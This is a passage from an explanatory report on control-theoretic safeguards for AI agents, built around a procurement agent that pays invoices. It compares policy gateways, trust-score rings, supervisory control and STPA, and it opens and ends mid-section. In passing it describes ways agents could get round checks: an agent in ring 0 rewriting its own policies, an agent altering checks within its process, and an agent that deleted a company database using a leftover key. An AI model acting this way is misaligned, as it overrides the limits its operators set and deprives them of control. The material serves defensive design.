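| Correction | Switch the heater off or on | Hold payments, lower the limits or stop the agent |

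The agent also has a smaller loop, in which the model requests a tool call, gets the result and chooses its next step. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that the model can correct itself only through the feedback that the surrounding software gives it. If the finance system returns "accepted" for a payment to a fraudster, the model gets no sign of the error. When the unpaid supplier complains weeks later, the complaint goes to a person rather than to the model.

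A refusal can also give the agent feedback. According to *The CASE Framework*, safeguards that feed their findings back into the agent's planning work better than those that only allow or block actions. A message such as "Refused: nobody has confirmed this supplier's new account" is therefore more useful to the procurement agent than an error code alone.

### Why delay matters

Suppose an agent takes two actions a second and a reviewer needs a minute to notice a problem and stop it. The number of actions that pass before any correction is

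rate × delay = 2 × 60 = 120

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them. If a reviewer takes a minute to respond, a company that wants to limit the agent to ten actions in that time would have to slow it to one action every six seconds. The company could slow only payments and let the agent read documents at full speed. If the reviewer instead checks each action before the agent takes it, a slow review delays the work rather than allowing damage.

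Late feedback can also turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. Suppose the procurement agent should keep 100 boxes of paper in stock, and stock falls to 60. The agent orders 40 more, but delivery takes five days. If it checks only the shelf, it orders another 40 boxes each day and has ordered 200 by the time the first delivery arrives.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) gives the limits for an idealised controller. At each step, the controller subtracts a fraction *α* of the error *e* that it measured *ℓ* steps earlier:

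*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *α* *e*ₜ₋ℓ

Without a lag, the error dies out for any *α* between 0 and 2, but with a lag of five steps, *α* must stay below about 0.285. A controller that corrects half of each measured error would settle quickly without the lag, but with it, the error would grow with each swing.

These limits come from the equation, not from observing agents. In the accompanying experiment, outside code calculated the corrections and told language models to follow them, so the results don't show that agents' own checking obeys the equation. It is still sound advice for a company to wait to see the effect of one change to an agent's limits before making another.

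### Hysteresis

Suppose software blocks the agent from sending payments whenever the policy engine refuses more than five requests in an hour, and lifts the restriction once the count falls to five or fewer. If the hourly counts are 4, 6, 4, 6 and 4, the restriction alternates between on and off each hour, and the agent keeps leaving tasks half finished.

Hysteresis prevents this by using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat might start the heater at 19°C and stop it at 21°C. The company could restrict the agent after more than five refusals in an hour and lift the restriction only after an hour with fewer than two. With the same counts, the agent would stay restricted from the second hour on.

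With a wider gap between the thresholds, the restriction turns on and off less often, but each interruption lasts longer. The company also has to choose a signal that can still show whether the problem remains while the restriction is on. An agent that can't send payments will get fewer refusals even if nobody has fixed the cause. For serious faults, it is safer to have a person reset the safeguard, as with the circuit breaker.

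*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) combines switching and delay in a "stability budget". Changes in the agent's behaviour, delays and reconfigurations each use part of the budget, and exceeding it can make the system unstable. Less frequent switching uses less of it. The paper leaves more complete guarantees to future work. A company would have trouble measuring how much of the budget any of these factors uses for a procurement agent.

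### How many situations can a supervisor handle?

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, then

kinds of outcome ≥ kinds of disturbance ÷ kinds of response

A supervisor with three responses to 12 kinds of problem can't reduce the results to fewer than four kinds. If only one kind of result is acceptable, some problems will have unacceptable results.

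A company can respond by giving the supervisor more options, such as lowering a payment, asking for a document or holding the payment until someone phones the supplier. It can also reduce the variety it has to control by giving the agent fewer tools and a fixed format for payments.

Goujon (2026), who names Ashby as an influence, argues in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* that people increasingly can't keep track of hundreds of interacting components or react as fast as incidents unfold. He proposes giving software more of this work, provided every autonomous action is explicitly authorised. The book gives reasons for this but no empirical results.

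Ashby's formula doesn't apply to refusals, because refusing a payment has the same immediate result whatever was wrong with it. This is useful because, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues, designers can't list all the ways an agent might fail. A gateway with fail-safe defaults can block even failures nobody foresaw, so the supervisor needs variety mainly to keep the agent useful.

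### Events that a supervisor can't prevent

In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory of supervisory control for systems that move from one distinct event to the next. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) summarises the theory's main distinction between controllable events, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable events, which it can't. The gateway can refuse the agent's payment request, but it can't stop a supplier from reporting fraud or the bank from completing a payment it has already received. A supervisor must therefore keep the system out of any state from which uncontrollable events alone could break a rule.

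In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) applied the theory to an agent that releases software. The agent writes a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a person's approval and starts the release. No release may go live while an incident has frozen releases. In the first design, a release that had started would finish by itself, so an incident could always occur between its start and finish. Gu and Zhu showed by calculation that no safe supervisor could ever let a release start.

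They solved this by splitting the release into two phases, with a final "publish" step that the supervisor could refuse. A company can do the same with payments. The agent's request would put a payment in a queue, and the gateway would check for fraud reports just before releasing the money to the bank.

Gu and Zhu represent the workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. Each approval produces one mark and each release consumes one:

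approvals left = approvals given − releases started ≥ 0

An agent could use a simple "approved" label again and again, but it can spend a mark only once.

The guarantee holds without a model of how the agent thinks, but only if the net starts in the correct state, follows the real system and records every fact on which safety depends, and if no action or outside event bypasses it. A gateway that mistakes the live database for a test copy would break the guarantee, as would an unreported incident.

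Refusals can also lead to more queries, because a language model may try again. Gu and Zhu found that refusing as little as possible can therefore lead to more refusals overall. In their example, the agent often asks to release too early if it has run the tests but not the security scan. When the chance of such a request is 90 percent, these requests add about 4.4 refusals per task. Requiring the scan first cuts this to about 1.2. If the estimate of the agent's behaviour is wrong, the company may pay for more queries, but the supervisor remains safe.

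Gu and Zhu also ran 10,000 simulated tasks at each of several rates of prompt injection. Their check allowed no unapproved releases. A filter that caught only injected requests let through unapproved releases in about 15 percent of tasks even without injections, because the simulated agent sometimes requested a release too early. A script simulated the agent, so the test doesn't show whether a real agent would finish its work after being refused. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful content in a permitted action, such as a hidden flaw in an approved patch.

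### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simpler one that engineers trust to keep the system safe, and a decision module that switches between them.

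The simple controller can do less than the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety within defined conditions. For the procurement agent, it could be a short program that pays recurring bills to confirmed accounts and leaves everything else for an employee.

The system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still correct the problem. An aircraft's backup controller, for example, can correct a steep bank if it takes over early enough. A backup program cannot recover money sent to a fraudster, so the decision module must check each payment request before the money moves. Some tasks also have no obvious safe fallback. An agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by continuing.

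*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt such ideas to language models as an open question, because these models fail more from faulty reasoning and ignored procedures than from broken hardware. Some projects borrow only part of the Simplex design. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, keeps the proposer separate from the evaluator but states that it doesn't inherit Simplex's formal guarantees.

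Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when such a guarantee would survive a change of model. Suppose a checker has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving any particular bad action. If the agent can try *k* different bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

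This is about 40 percent for ten tries and 92 percent for 50. The agent doesn't need to be malicious, only persistent.

Wan and colleagues address this by working out the whole set of permitted actions before considering the agent's proposal, and by controlling the chance that the set contains anything unsafe. The gateway could list the invoices payable today, with their amounts and accounts, and let the agent choose only from that list. If the fallback is trustworthy and the agent cannot bypass the gateway, the limit on risk holds for any model.

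They also proved a limit that no checker can escape. Let *r* be the risk of approving an unsafe action, *m* the chance of failing to approve a safe one, and *d* how well the evidence distinguishes the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then

*r* + *m* + *d* ≥ 1

Suppose a forged email asking to change a supplier's bank account looks exactly like a genuine one, so *d* is 0. A checker that approves 90 percent of genuine changes must also approve at least 90 percent of forged ones. If a phone call to the supplier raises *d* to 0.8, the minimum falls to 10 percent. The company needs better evidence here because a more sophisticated checker can't lower the minimum using the same evidence.

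### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes its chain of reasoning, which goes from losses to the hazards that could cause them, then to unsafe commands, and finally to constraints that prevent those commands. Analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For "pay invoice", the results might be:

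| Type of unsafe command | Example | Feedback needed | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent leaves a valid invoice unpaid, and the supplier stops deliveries | A list of invoices close to their due dates | Alert an employee three days before an unpaid invoice is due |
| Given wrongly | The agent pays a fraudster's account | The supplier's confirmation of the account | Hold payments to a changed account until someone confirms it |
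| Given at the wrong time | The agent pays before the goods arrive | The warehouse's delivery record | Require the delivery record before payment |
| Stopped too soon | The agent pays two of three instalments and loses track of the third | A record of what the company still owes | Keep the payment schedule outside the agent's prompt |

The last type also covers commands that continue too long, such as monthly payments after a contract has ended. The first type is easy to overlook because most safeguards only block actions, and a gateway can't fix a missing payment by blocking something.

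Analysts can apply the same questions to the supervisor's commands. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for an engineer's command to shut down an AI model. The engineer might not give the command when the model stops responding, might give it when the model is working normally, or might wait until the model has refused several commands.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, for both planned and working agent systems. They recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for investigating incidents.

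*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent. In its example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent reveals the nature of the appointment when it emails colleagues to move the meeting. The analysis starts with what each affected person values, such as privacy or timely notice, and turns these values into requirements, then into rules that software can check. One rule forbids emails that contain information private to someone other than the recipient. Another requires the agent to email every attendee after changing an event.

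Doshi and colleagues then used Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model for violations. It quickly found ways for private data to leak when the rules were absent. With the rules in place, it found no leaks in sequences up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The researchers had not yet built the engine that would enforce the rules on a real agent, and the rules work only if someone labels private data correctly.

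STPA doesn't guarantee that analysts will find every hazard. Language models can help with the analysis, but they also add hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to tools that use language models in this way and found that a tool might email a report that still contained errors or fail to log a model's answer.

### A feedback loop for a simulated robot

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) tested how much continuous feedback adds to checks made beforehand for embodied agents, which act through robots. It uses a loop from earlier work on self-managing computers that monitors the system, analyses the data, plans a response and carries it out, using a shared store of policies. The software can adjust or refuse a request before the robot starts. Once it has started, the software can pause the robot, reverse its action or call a person.

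The researchers simulated a robot arm on a moving base and ran 1,000 trials for each method. Half of the trials included an unauthorised request. The others included a problem during the task, such as too much force or a person coming too close.

| Method | Unauthorised requests blocked | Problems detected during the task | Unsafe actions that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
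| No supervision | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Two filters that check only beforehand | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% and 38.3% |
| Separate safety checks in each robot skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Full feedback loop | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The full loop was no better than the filters at blocking unauthorised requests. Its advantage came from detecting and handling problems after the robot had started. When Qin and colleagues removed the monitor, detection fell to zero.

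The 61.3 percent detection rate mostly reflects the monitor's sensitivity, which the researchers set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in four environments, an average of 0.6. At full sensitivity it detected 96.4 percent of problems, but the results don't include the false alarms that might cause. The monitor detected only 24.8 percent of cases in which a person came too close, because it didn't use that signal in most environments. The simulation also drew requests at random instead of having a language model choose them.

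The experiment therefore supports the structure of the loop more than the particular numbers. Monitoring during a task matters most when the task takes time and conditions can change. It would help a procurement agent negotiate a contract over several weeks, but a payment may finish before a monitor can react.

### Widening an agent's permissions

Graduated autonomy means giving an agent more freedom in stages. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At middle levels, the computer suggests an action and waits for approval, or acts unless a person objects in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without involving anyone.

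Software companies use a similar approach when they release a new version to a small share of users, watch for errors, and then extend the release or withdraw it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend combining these ideas for agents. They advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, add access and independence gradually, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. Qin and colleagues similarly suggest relaxing a robot's policies as confidence grows.

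A company could give the procurement agent these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do without approval | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices and draft payments | 300 consecutive drafts that employees have checked and found correct |
| 2 | Pay established suppliers up to $1,000 | 300 consecutive payments that match orders, deliveries and bank statements |
| 3 | Pay established suppliers up to $10,000 | None, because larger payments and new accounts always need a person |

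The agent moves up through the stages slowly and down quickly, which is a form of hysteresis. A single payment to a wrong account, or a change of model, would send it back to the first stage.

An agent could handle 300 cases in a row correctly and still have an error rate of about 1 percent, which would mean three wrong payments every ten working days. The $1,000 limit keeps such errors affordable while the company gathers more evidence.

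Success with small payments also doesn't show that the agent can handle large ones, which give fraudsters a stronger reason to attack. The company should test the agent with simulated attacks each time before allowing it to make larger payments. It should count only cases that someone has checked against independent records, not approvals alone.

### What works without a model of the agent?

Engineers can use classical control theory to guarantee that an autopilot is stable because they have equations for how the aircraft responds and instruments that measure its height, speed and angle. They can also determine whether a system is observable, meaning that its internal state can be worked out from its outputs. No comparable equation predicts what a language model will do after reading an email. An agent's state includes its whole prompt and memory, and even a complete copy of that state wouldn't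 show how far the agent was off target.

The methods differ in how much they depend on such a model:

| Method | What it needs | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Stability calculations | Equations for how the system responds | Analogy for the agent as a whole |
| Hysteresis | A signal that software can measure | Direct adoption |
| Requisite variety | A count of disturbances and responses | Analogy, though a useful rule of thumb |
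| Supervisory control | A model of the workflow and a gateway that nothing can bypass | Structural transfer |
| Simplex | A trusted fallback and enough time to switch to it | Structural transfer if both exist |
| STPA | A map of who gives commands and who gets feedback | Direct adoption |
| Graduated autonomy | Many past cases that resemble the next ones | Structural transfer |

Supervisory control and Simplex still apply to AI agents because engineers can model the tools and the workflow even when they can't model the agent. STPA also applies because it doesn't depend on equations, but for the same reason it can't provide a mathematical guarantee by itself.

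Engineers can also keep the language model out of the part of the system that needs precise control. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes designs in which a conventional controller runs the fast loop and the model only adjusts that controller. Engineers can then treat a slow answer from the model as a delay and a missing answer as a lost message, both of which control theory already covers. In a refrigerated warehouse, for example, the model could propose a new target temperature within a fixed safe range. An ordinary thermostat would hold the temperature there, and would keep the food cold even if the model stopped answering.

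## What happens to a system's design when the patterns are layered?

A company that lets an agent pay invoices needs most of the patterns: an identity for the agent, rules for its tool calls, spending limits, logs and a way to reverse mistakes. Combining them restricts how engineers can build the system, because some patterns depend on or interfere with others. Two designs from 2026 show this in detail. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is software that companies can install, while Tallam's five-plane architecture is mainly a specification.

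### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* compares agents to untrusted programs that share one computer, a problem that operating systems solved decades ago. Its main parts all have older ancestors:

| Part | What it does | Ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Checks each tool call before it runs | Operating system kernels |
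| Identities | Give each agent a cryptographic key, a list of capabilities and a human sponsor | Service meshes, which manage connections between programs |
| Trust scores | Rate each agent's behaviour from 0 to 1,000 | Reputation systems |
| Privilege rings | Give agents with higher scores more access | Processor rings |
| Sagas | Compensate for completed steps when a later one fails | Database transactions |

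Several parts of the system can affect one request. Suppose the procurement agent tries to delete a supplier's record. In mosiddi's sample policy, any deletion needs two approvals within 30 minutes. The agent's ring must also allow it to use the deletion tool, and its ring depends on its trust score.

*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) adds controls for groups of agents. An agent first declares which actions it plans to take, and a person or program approves the plan. The toolkit then compares each action with the plan, and can deny, log or "soft-block" any action that wasn't declared. A soft-blocked action still goes ahead, but the toolkit lowers the agent's score and sends an alert. That response may be enough for an unexpected search, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

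The toolkit can also apply one limit to several agents. In Siddique's example, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls in a minute. Each stays below the limit of 100, but the total is 105, so the toolkit slows them down. The agents report their own counts, and a faulty agent might leave some calls out, so a company should have its gateway count the calls.

Siddique's version runs inside the agent's process, which avoids the delay of contacting a separate program. But an agent that can run code there might alter or bypass the checks. mosiddi also describes running the toolkit in a separate container beside the agent. This is safer for coding agents, as long as the agent's container can reach the systems it uses only through the toolkit's container.

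### Do trust scores work like processor rings?

Processor rings come from Multics, an operating system that engineers began building in the 1960s. PC processors have four rings, although most operating systems use only two. The core of the operating system runs in ring 0 and controls the whole machine. Ordinary programs run in ring 3, no matter how long they have worked without faults. The processor blocks them from controlling the hardware directly, so they must send requests to the operating system.

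In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent can move between rings. New agents start in ring 3 and gain access as their scores rise:

| Ring | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Everything, including changing the policies |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | More powerful tools and coordination of other agents |
| 2 | 400 to 699 | Ordinary tools within the agent's assigned scope |
| 3 | Below 400 | Reading only, in a sandbox |

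Blocking works much as it does in a processor, since the toolkit refuses a ring 1 operation to a ring 2 agent regardless of what the agent writes. That part is a structural transfer, although software enforces the limit instead of hardware. Promotion is only an analogy, because the toolkit moves agents to a more powerful ring for good behaviour and processors don't do this with programs.

Promotion also weakens the protection. A score is based on past behaviour, but a forged email can change what an agent does within a single task. An agent with a score of 950 still has that score when it requests a payment to the fraudster. An agent in Ring 0 can also change the policies, so it can remove the rule that restrains it. Anderson's reference monitor had to be safe from this kind of tampering.

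A company can keep the useful part by letting scores reduce access but never raise it above a limit that a person has set:

agent's ring = the higher number of (ring its owner allows, ring its score earns)

If the owner allows the procurement agent ring 2, a score of 950 leaves it there and a score of 350 moves it to ring 3. mosiddi says companies can change the rings and thresholds, so they can also reserve ring 0 for people.

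Goujon proposes a similar rule in the AAM/5C model, a seven-layer design for companies' computer systems. Permission may depend only on facts that a component other than the agent has confirmed. Anything the agent reports about itself can only add restrictions. In Goujon's example, a sales agent rates how well a proposed discount fits the company's goals. A missing rating or one below 0.85 lowers the largest discount the agent may offer, but a high rating never raises that limit.

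### The five-plane architecture

Tallam's architecture puts each decision in one place, the reasoning plane, and four other planes carry it out with equipment most companies already have. The network plane controls connections, the identity plane issues credentials, the endpoint plane checks the machine the agent runs on, and the data plane limits which records the agent can reach.

The reasoning plane considers the whole chain of delegation. If *K*₀ to *K*ₙ are the sets of permissions that each person or agent in the chain holds, the last agent may use only those that appear in every set:

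*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

Suppose Maria may read contracts, make payments and edit supplier records. The procurement agent may only read contracts and make payments, and its sub-agent may only read contracts. OAuth token exchange lets the authorisation server decide whether permissions shrink at each step like this, whereas Tallam always requires it.

Most policy engines either allow or deny an action. The reasoning plane can also pause an action, send it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back earlier steps. It can do so at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system seals the audit record.

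Tallam follows an agent as it retrieves a quarterly report to summarise. The data plane first restricts the search to documents the user may read. When the agent selects the reading tool, the reasoning plane removes its permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. It then changes the request so that codes replace personal details in the report. Every plane adds its result to a single audit record.

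Tallam also ties human approval to an action's effect rather than the tool's name. A rule about external email would miss an agent that adds an outsider to a meeting, which sends that person the meeting's details. If the email and calendar tools both require the same "transmit externally" permission, one approval rule covers them. For the procurement agent, a rule about spending money should cover refunds, credits and gift cards as well as payments.

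The design depends on software that many companies don't have. Nearly every agent framework lets engineers intercept a tool call, but few let them intercept a plan. Tallam suggests starting with tool calls and adding the other interception points as frameworks support them. Tallam also acknowledges that concentrating decisions in one place creates a risk, because an attacker who takes over the reasoning plane controls all of them.

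### Comparison with a five-layer scheme

Chen and colleagues reached a third arrangement by reviewing 50 papers, mostly about agent security, and combining their recommendations. The three designs overlap, but their layers don't correspond exactly:

| Layer in Chen and colleagues' scheme | Nearest part of Microsoft's toolkit | Nearest part of the five planes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user's intent separate from untrusted text | Declared and approved plans | Checks on the agent's plan |
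| Check permissions before each tool call | Policy engine | Reasoning and identity planes |
| Contain the tools while they run | Sandboxes and limits on resources | Network and endpoint planes |
| Protect memory and record where data came from | Voting among models and linked audit records | Signed audit records |
| Review tools before use and manage them afterwards | Signed plugins and staged releases | No separate plane |

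The bottom rows describe the least developed area. Of the 12 defences that Chen and colleagues compared, none protected an agent's memory and only one checked the origin of its tools. They wrote in March 2026 that no deployed system had all five layers. Microsoft released a toolkit the next month with at least one component for each layer, but a component may cover only part of its layer. For example, Microsoft relies on majority voting among models to counter poisoned memory, which can fail because models often make the same mistakes.

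### What the published figures measure

The best-known figures for these designs come from the people who made them:

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent of policy checks take under 0.1 milliseconds | Microsoft, about its own toolkit | Time spent waiting for approvals or other systems |
| More than 9,500 software tests | Microsoft, about its own toolkit | How many real attacks succeed |
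| 5,000 of 5,000 attempts to gain extra permissions rejected | Tallam's own engine | Whether a company's real systems enforce the result |
| An average decision takes about 5 to 15 microseconds | Tallam's own engine, with 32 rules and simulated planes | Delays in the real planes |
| Authorisation within 500 milliseconds | Goujon's design target | Anything, since nobody has measured it |

These figures show that the components can be fast and follow their specifications, but they don't measure how much safer the components would make a company. Siddique's five industry demonstrations can run without a live model, so they show that the rules respond to a prepared action but not what an agent would try next.

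Independent testers would attack a complete system and also count the ordinary tasks it failed to finish. Researchers have done this for narrower designs. For example, *Bounded Agents* reran the policy engine Progent with different rules. Tallam proposes a similar test for the five planes, with measures that include how often they block legitimate actions and how often they call for a person.

Tallam argues that safety and usefulness mostly rise together, since regulated companies won't deploy an agent without controls. This is plausible for a bank deciding whether to use agents at all, but less helpful to a company choosing between two sets of controls, because the stricter set may block more work, as CaMeL did.

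### Which patterns depend on which

A pattern often relies on information that another pattern produces, so engineers can't add them in just any order:

| Pattern | What it needs first | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Verified identities and a record of delegation | It applies the right rule to the wrong agent |
| Audit trail | Policy decisions, including refusals | An auditor sees what happened but not whether anyone allowed it |
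| Rollback | Tools whose effects and compensating actions engineers know | Software reports a recovery that never happened |
| Human approval | An exact, fixed description of the action | The agent changes the payment after approval |
| Trust score | Stable identities and checked results | The score rewards mistakes that nobody noticed |
| Stop control | A list of the agent's sub-agents and tokens | A sub-agent keeps working |

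Dependencies can also form a loop. Microsoft's policy engine can lower an agent's trust score when it classifies an action as dangerous. If the classification is wrong, the agent may drop to a lower ring, where the toolkit refuses actions it would previously have allowed. If those refusals also count as violations, the score falls further. To break the loop, a company can stop counting refusals caused by the demotion as violations and restore the score once a person confirms the false alarm.

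### Four constraints on the design

First, every action has to pass a checkpoint, though the checkpoints don't have to be on one central machine. Goujon puts separate checkpoints in front of outgoing calls, internal commands, infrastructure and data. Each one checks that the permission's signatures are valid, that the policy and keys are current, that the action matches exactly what the permission covers, that the permission hasn't expired or already been used, and that the agent isn't in quarantine.

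The second constraint is that tools need typed interfaces, which give each value a name and a permitted form. A payment tool might have this description:

```
{
  "tool": "create_payment",
  "inputs": {
    "invoice": "number of an invoice on file",
    "amount": "whole number of cents",
    "account": "number from the supplier register"
  },
  "permission": "spend_money",
  "reversible": "only until the bank receives it",
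  "undo": "cancel_payment"
}
```

A policy engine can compare this amount with a limit, and a saga can find the compensating action. Neither is easy with a general tool that accepts any command as text.

Third, the system must keep its important records outside the model, including approvals, spending totals, unfinished sagas and the labels on untrusted data. The toolkit's policy engine is stateless, so each request carries its own context and any copy of the engine can handle it. If a rule depends on an agent's history, the gateway therefore has to add the agent's earlier actions to each request. In Tallam's design, the reasoning plane itself keeps the history.

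The agent should never hold the credentials for the systems it uses, because they would let it bypass the gateway. Engineers must also remove old keys from code, files and logs, where an agent might find one, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did.

### When the patterns conflict

Revoking an agent's rights can stop it from reversing steps it has already completed. Suppose a monitor suspends the procurement agent after it has reserved $18,400 in the budget and recorded the payment in the ledger. Goujon's checkpoints reject every request from a quarantined agent, including one to release the money. Under Tallam's rule, permission for an action also covers the compensating action that reverses it, but a suspect agent should not carry it out. A company can give this job to a separate recovery program that has its own identity and contains no language model. The program could perform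 only the compensating actions listed for the steps the agent had completed.

A stop can also leave a saga half finished. Microsoft's toolkit has both a kill switch and sagas, but mosiddi doesn't explain which takes priority. The safest order is to block all new calls at once and then let the recovery program deal with the unfinished task. What it should do depends on where the agent stopped:

| Last recorded step | What the recovery program does |
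|---|---|
| Budget reserved | Releases the reservation |
| Payment recorded in the ledger | Adds a reversing entry, then releases the reservation |
| Payment requested, result unknown | Asks the bank for the payment's status before changing anything |
| Payment made | Keeps the ledger entry and sends the supplier a standard notice |

This needs a saga log that the agent can't edit. If an attacker may have altered the log, or the payment looks fraudulent, a person should decide what happens next.

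Failing closed makes a system safer but less available. Suppose a payment needs five services, each of which works 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all five work at once about 99.5 percent of the time (0.999⁵). The agent's payments would be blocked for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes if they depended on only one service.

Goujon's answer is the capability envelope, which gives an agent permission in advance for a limited set of lower-risk actions. A checkpoint can enforce the envelope without contacting the central policy engine. The envelope expires quickly and has a quota, and the company can revoke it. The checkpoint refuses the action if its list of revoked permissions is too old. During an outage, the procurement agent could still read invoices and draft up to 50 payments in an hour, but not send any.

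Companies can treat records in a similar way. Goujon requires a checkpoint to log an action before passing it on, and to refuse it if logging fails. By contrast, when Siddique's tool for reconstructing past decisions can't reach one of its sources, it returns a partial report with a completeness score. These rules are compatible because an investigator can request the report again later, but nobody can recover an entry that the system never wrote.

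Trust scores that fall with disuse penalise agents that rarely work. Suppose an agent prepares tax forms once a year and its score drops by, say, 10 points for each idle week. If it finished last year's work with a score of 900, it would begin this year's with 380, in the lowest ring. It might then have to wait for approvals at the one time the company needs it. Or its owner might give it pointless tasks all year to keep the score up.

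mosiddi defends the decay on the grounds that agents must keep demonstrating that they deserve trust, but offers no remedy for rarely used ones. A better approach might be to keep the old score and require a short test before the agent resumes work. The company should also repeat the test whenever the model, tools or instructions change, since those changes make old evidence less relevant than idleness does.

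Slow approvals conflict with short-lived credentials. If two managers have 30 minutes to approve a deletion, a token that lasts 15 minutes may expire before they answer. A longer-lasting token would give a thief more time to use it. The authorisation server can instead issue the token after the second approval, once the gateway has confirmed that the record hasn't changed.

### How false alarms add up

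Each extra check has some chance of blocking a legitimate action. Suppose an action has to pass five checks, each of which wrongly blocks 2 percent of legitimate actions. If their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one of them blocks is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

An agent usually takes many actions. The chance that a legitimate task of 20 actions passes all the checks without a false alarm is

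0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent

For 95 percent of these tasks to finish without a wrongful block, each check could wrongly block only about one action in 2,000. Few of the defences described in earlier sections come close to that rate.

Independent checks block more legitimate actions than overlapping ones, and only checks that object to different actions would block more. If all five checks object to the same 2 percent of actions, together they block only 2 percent, and about 67 percent of the tasks pass. Overlap is therefore an advantage for false alarms, but it is dangerous when the checks miss the same attacks.

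A company can reduce false alarms by using strict checks only where they matter. Suppose just two of the 20 actions, an email and a payment, go through all five checks. The other 18 face one simple rule that wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of actions. The chance of an untouched task is then

0.98¹⁰ × 0.999¹⁸ ≈ 80 percent

### Do separate checks fail separately?

Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only

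0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent

Suppose a shared flaw lets 5 percent of attacks through all three checks. Each check still misses 10 percent on its own, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Together they miss at least 5 percent, which is 50 times the rate in the first calculation. Adding a fourth check with the same flaw wouldn't reduce this minimum.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in software. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

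Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programmers who had never worked together had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem.

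The experiment shows that engineers can't calculate the reliability of a group by multiplying its members' error rates, even when different people built each member. It doesn't show that a second check is useless, and its numbers don't apply to agents because it covered one program and mostly inexperienced programmers.

Microsoft describes its toolkit as having "multiple independent layers", each addressing different threats. The layers do different jobs, but some share inputs. If the first component accepts a false identity, the policy engine, the trust score and the audit trail may all rely on it. When the components run in one process, a single flaw in that process can also affect them all.

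The five planes are even less independent, because the reasoning plane makes one decision and the others carry it out. A mistaken permission therefore goes through all of them. Tallam rejects letting each plane decide for itself because none would have the agent's plan or the full chain of delegation. That is a good reason to give one component all the information. For large payments, a company could still add a check against independent evidence that the reasoning plane can't change.

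Engineers can measure the overlap by running the same attacks against every check and counting how many get past all of them. In Jing's comparison of the four roles with and without a sandbox, for example, the sandbox caught many attacks that the other controls missed.

### How much delay do the checks add?

At Microsoft's figure of 0.1 milliseconds per policy check, 20 actions would add only about two milliseconds. A complete authorisation can take much longer, because other systems have to verify identities and issue tokens. Goujon divides a target of 500 milliseconds among five stages:

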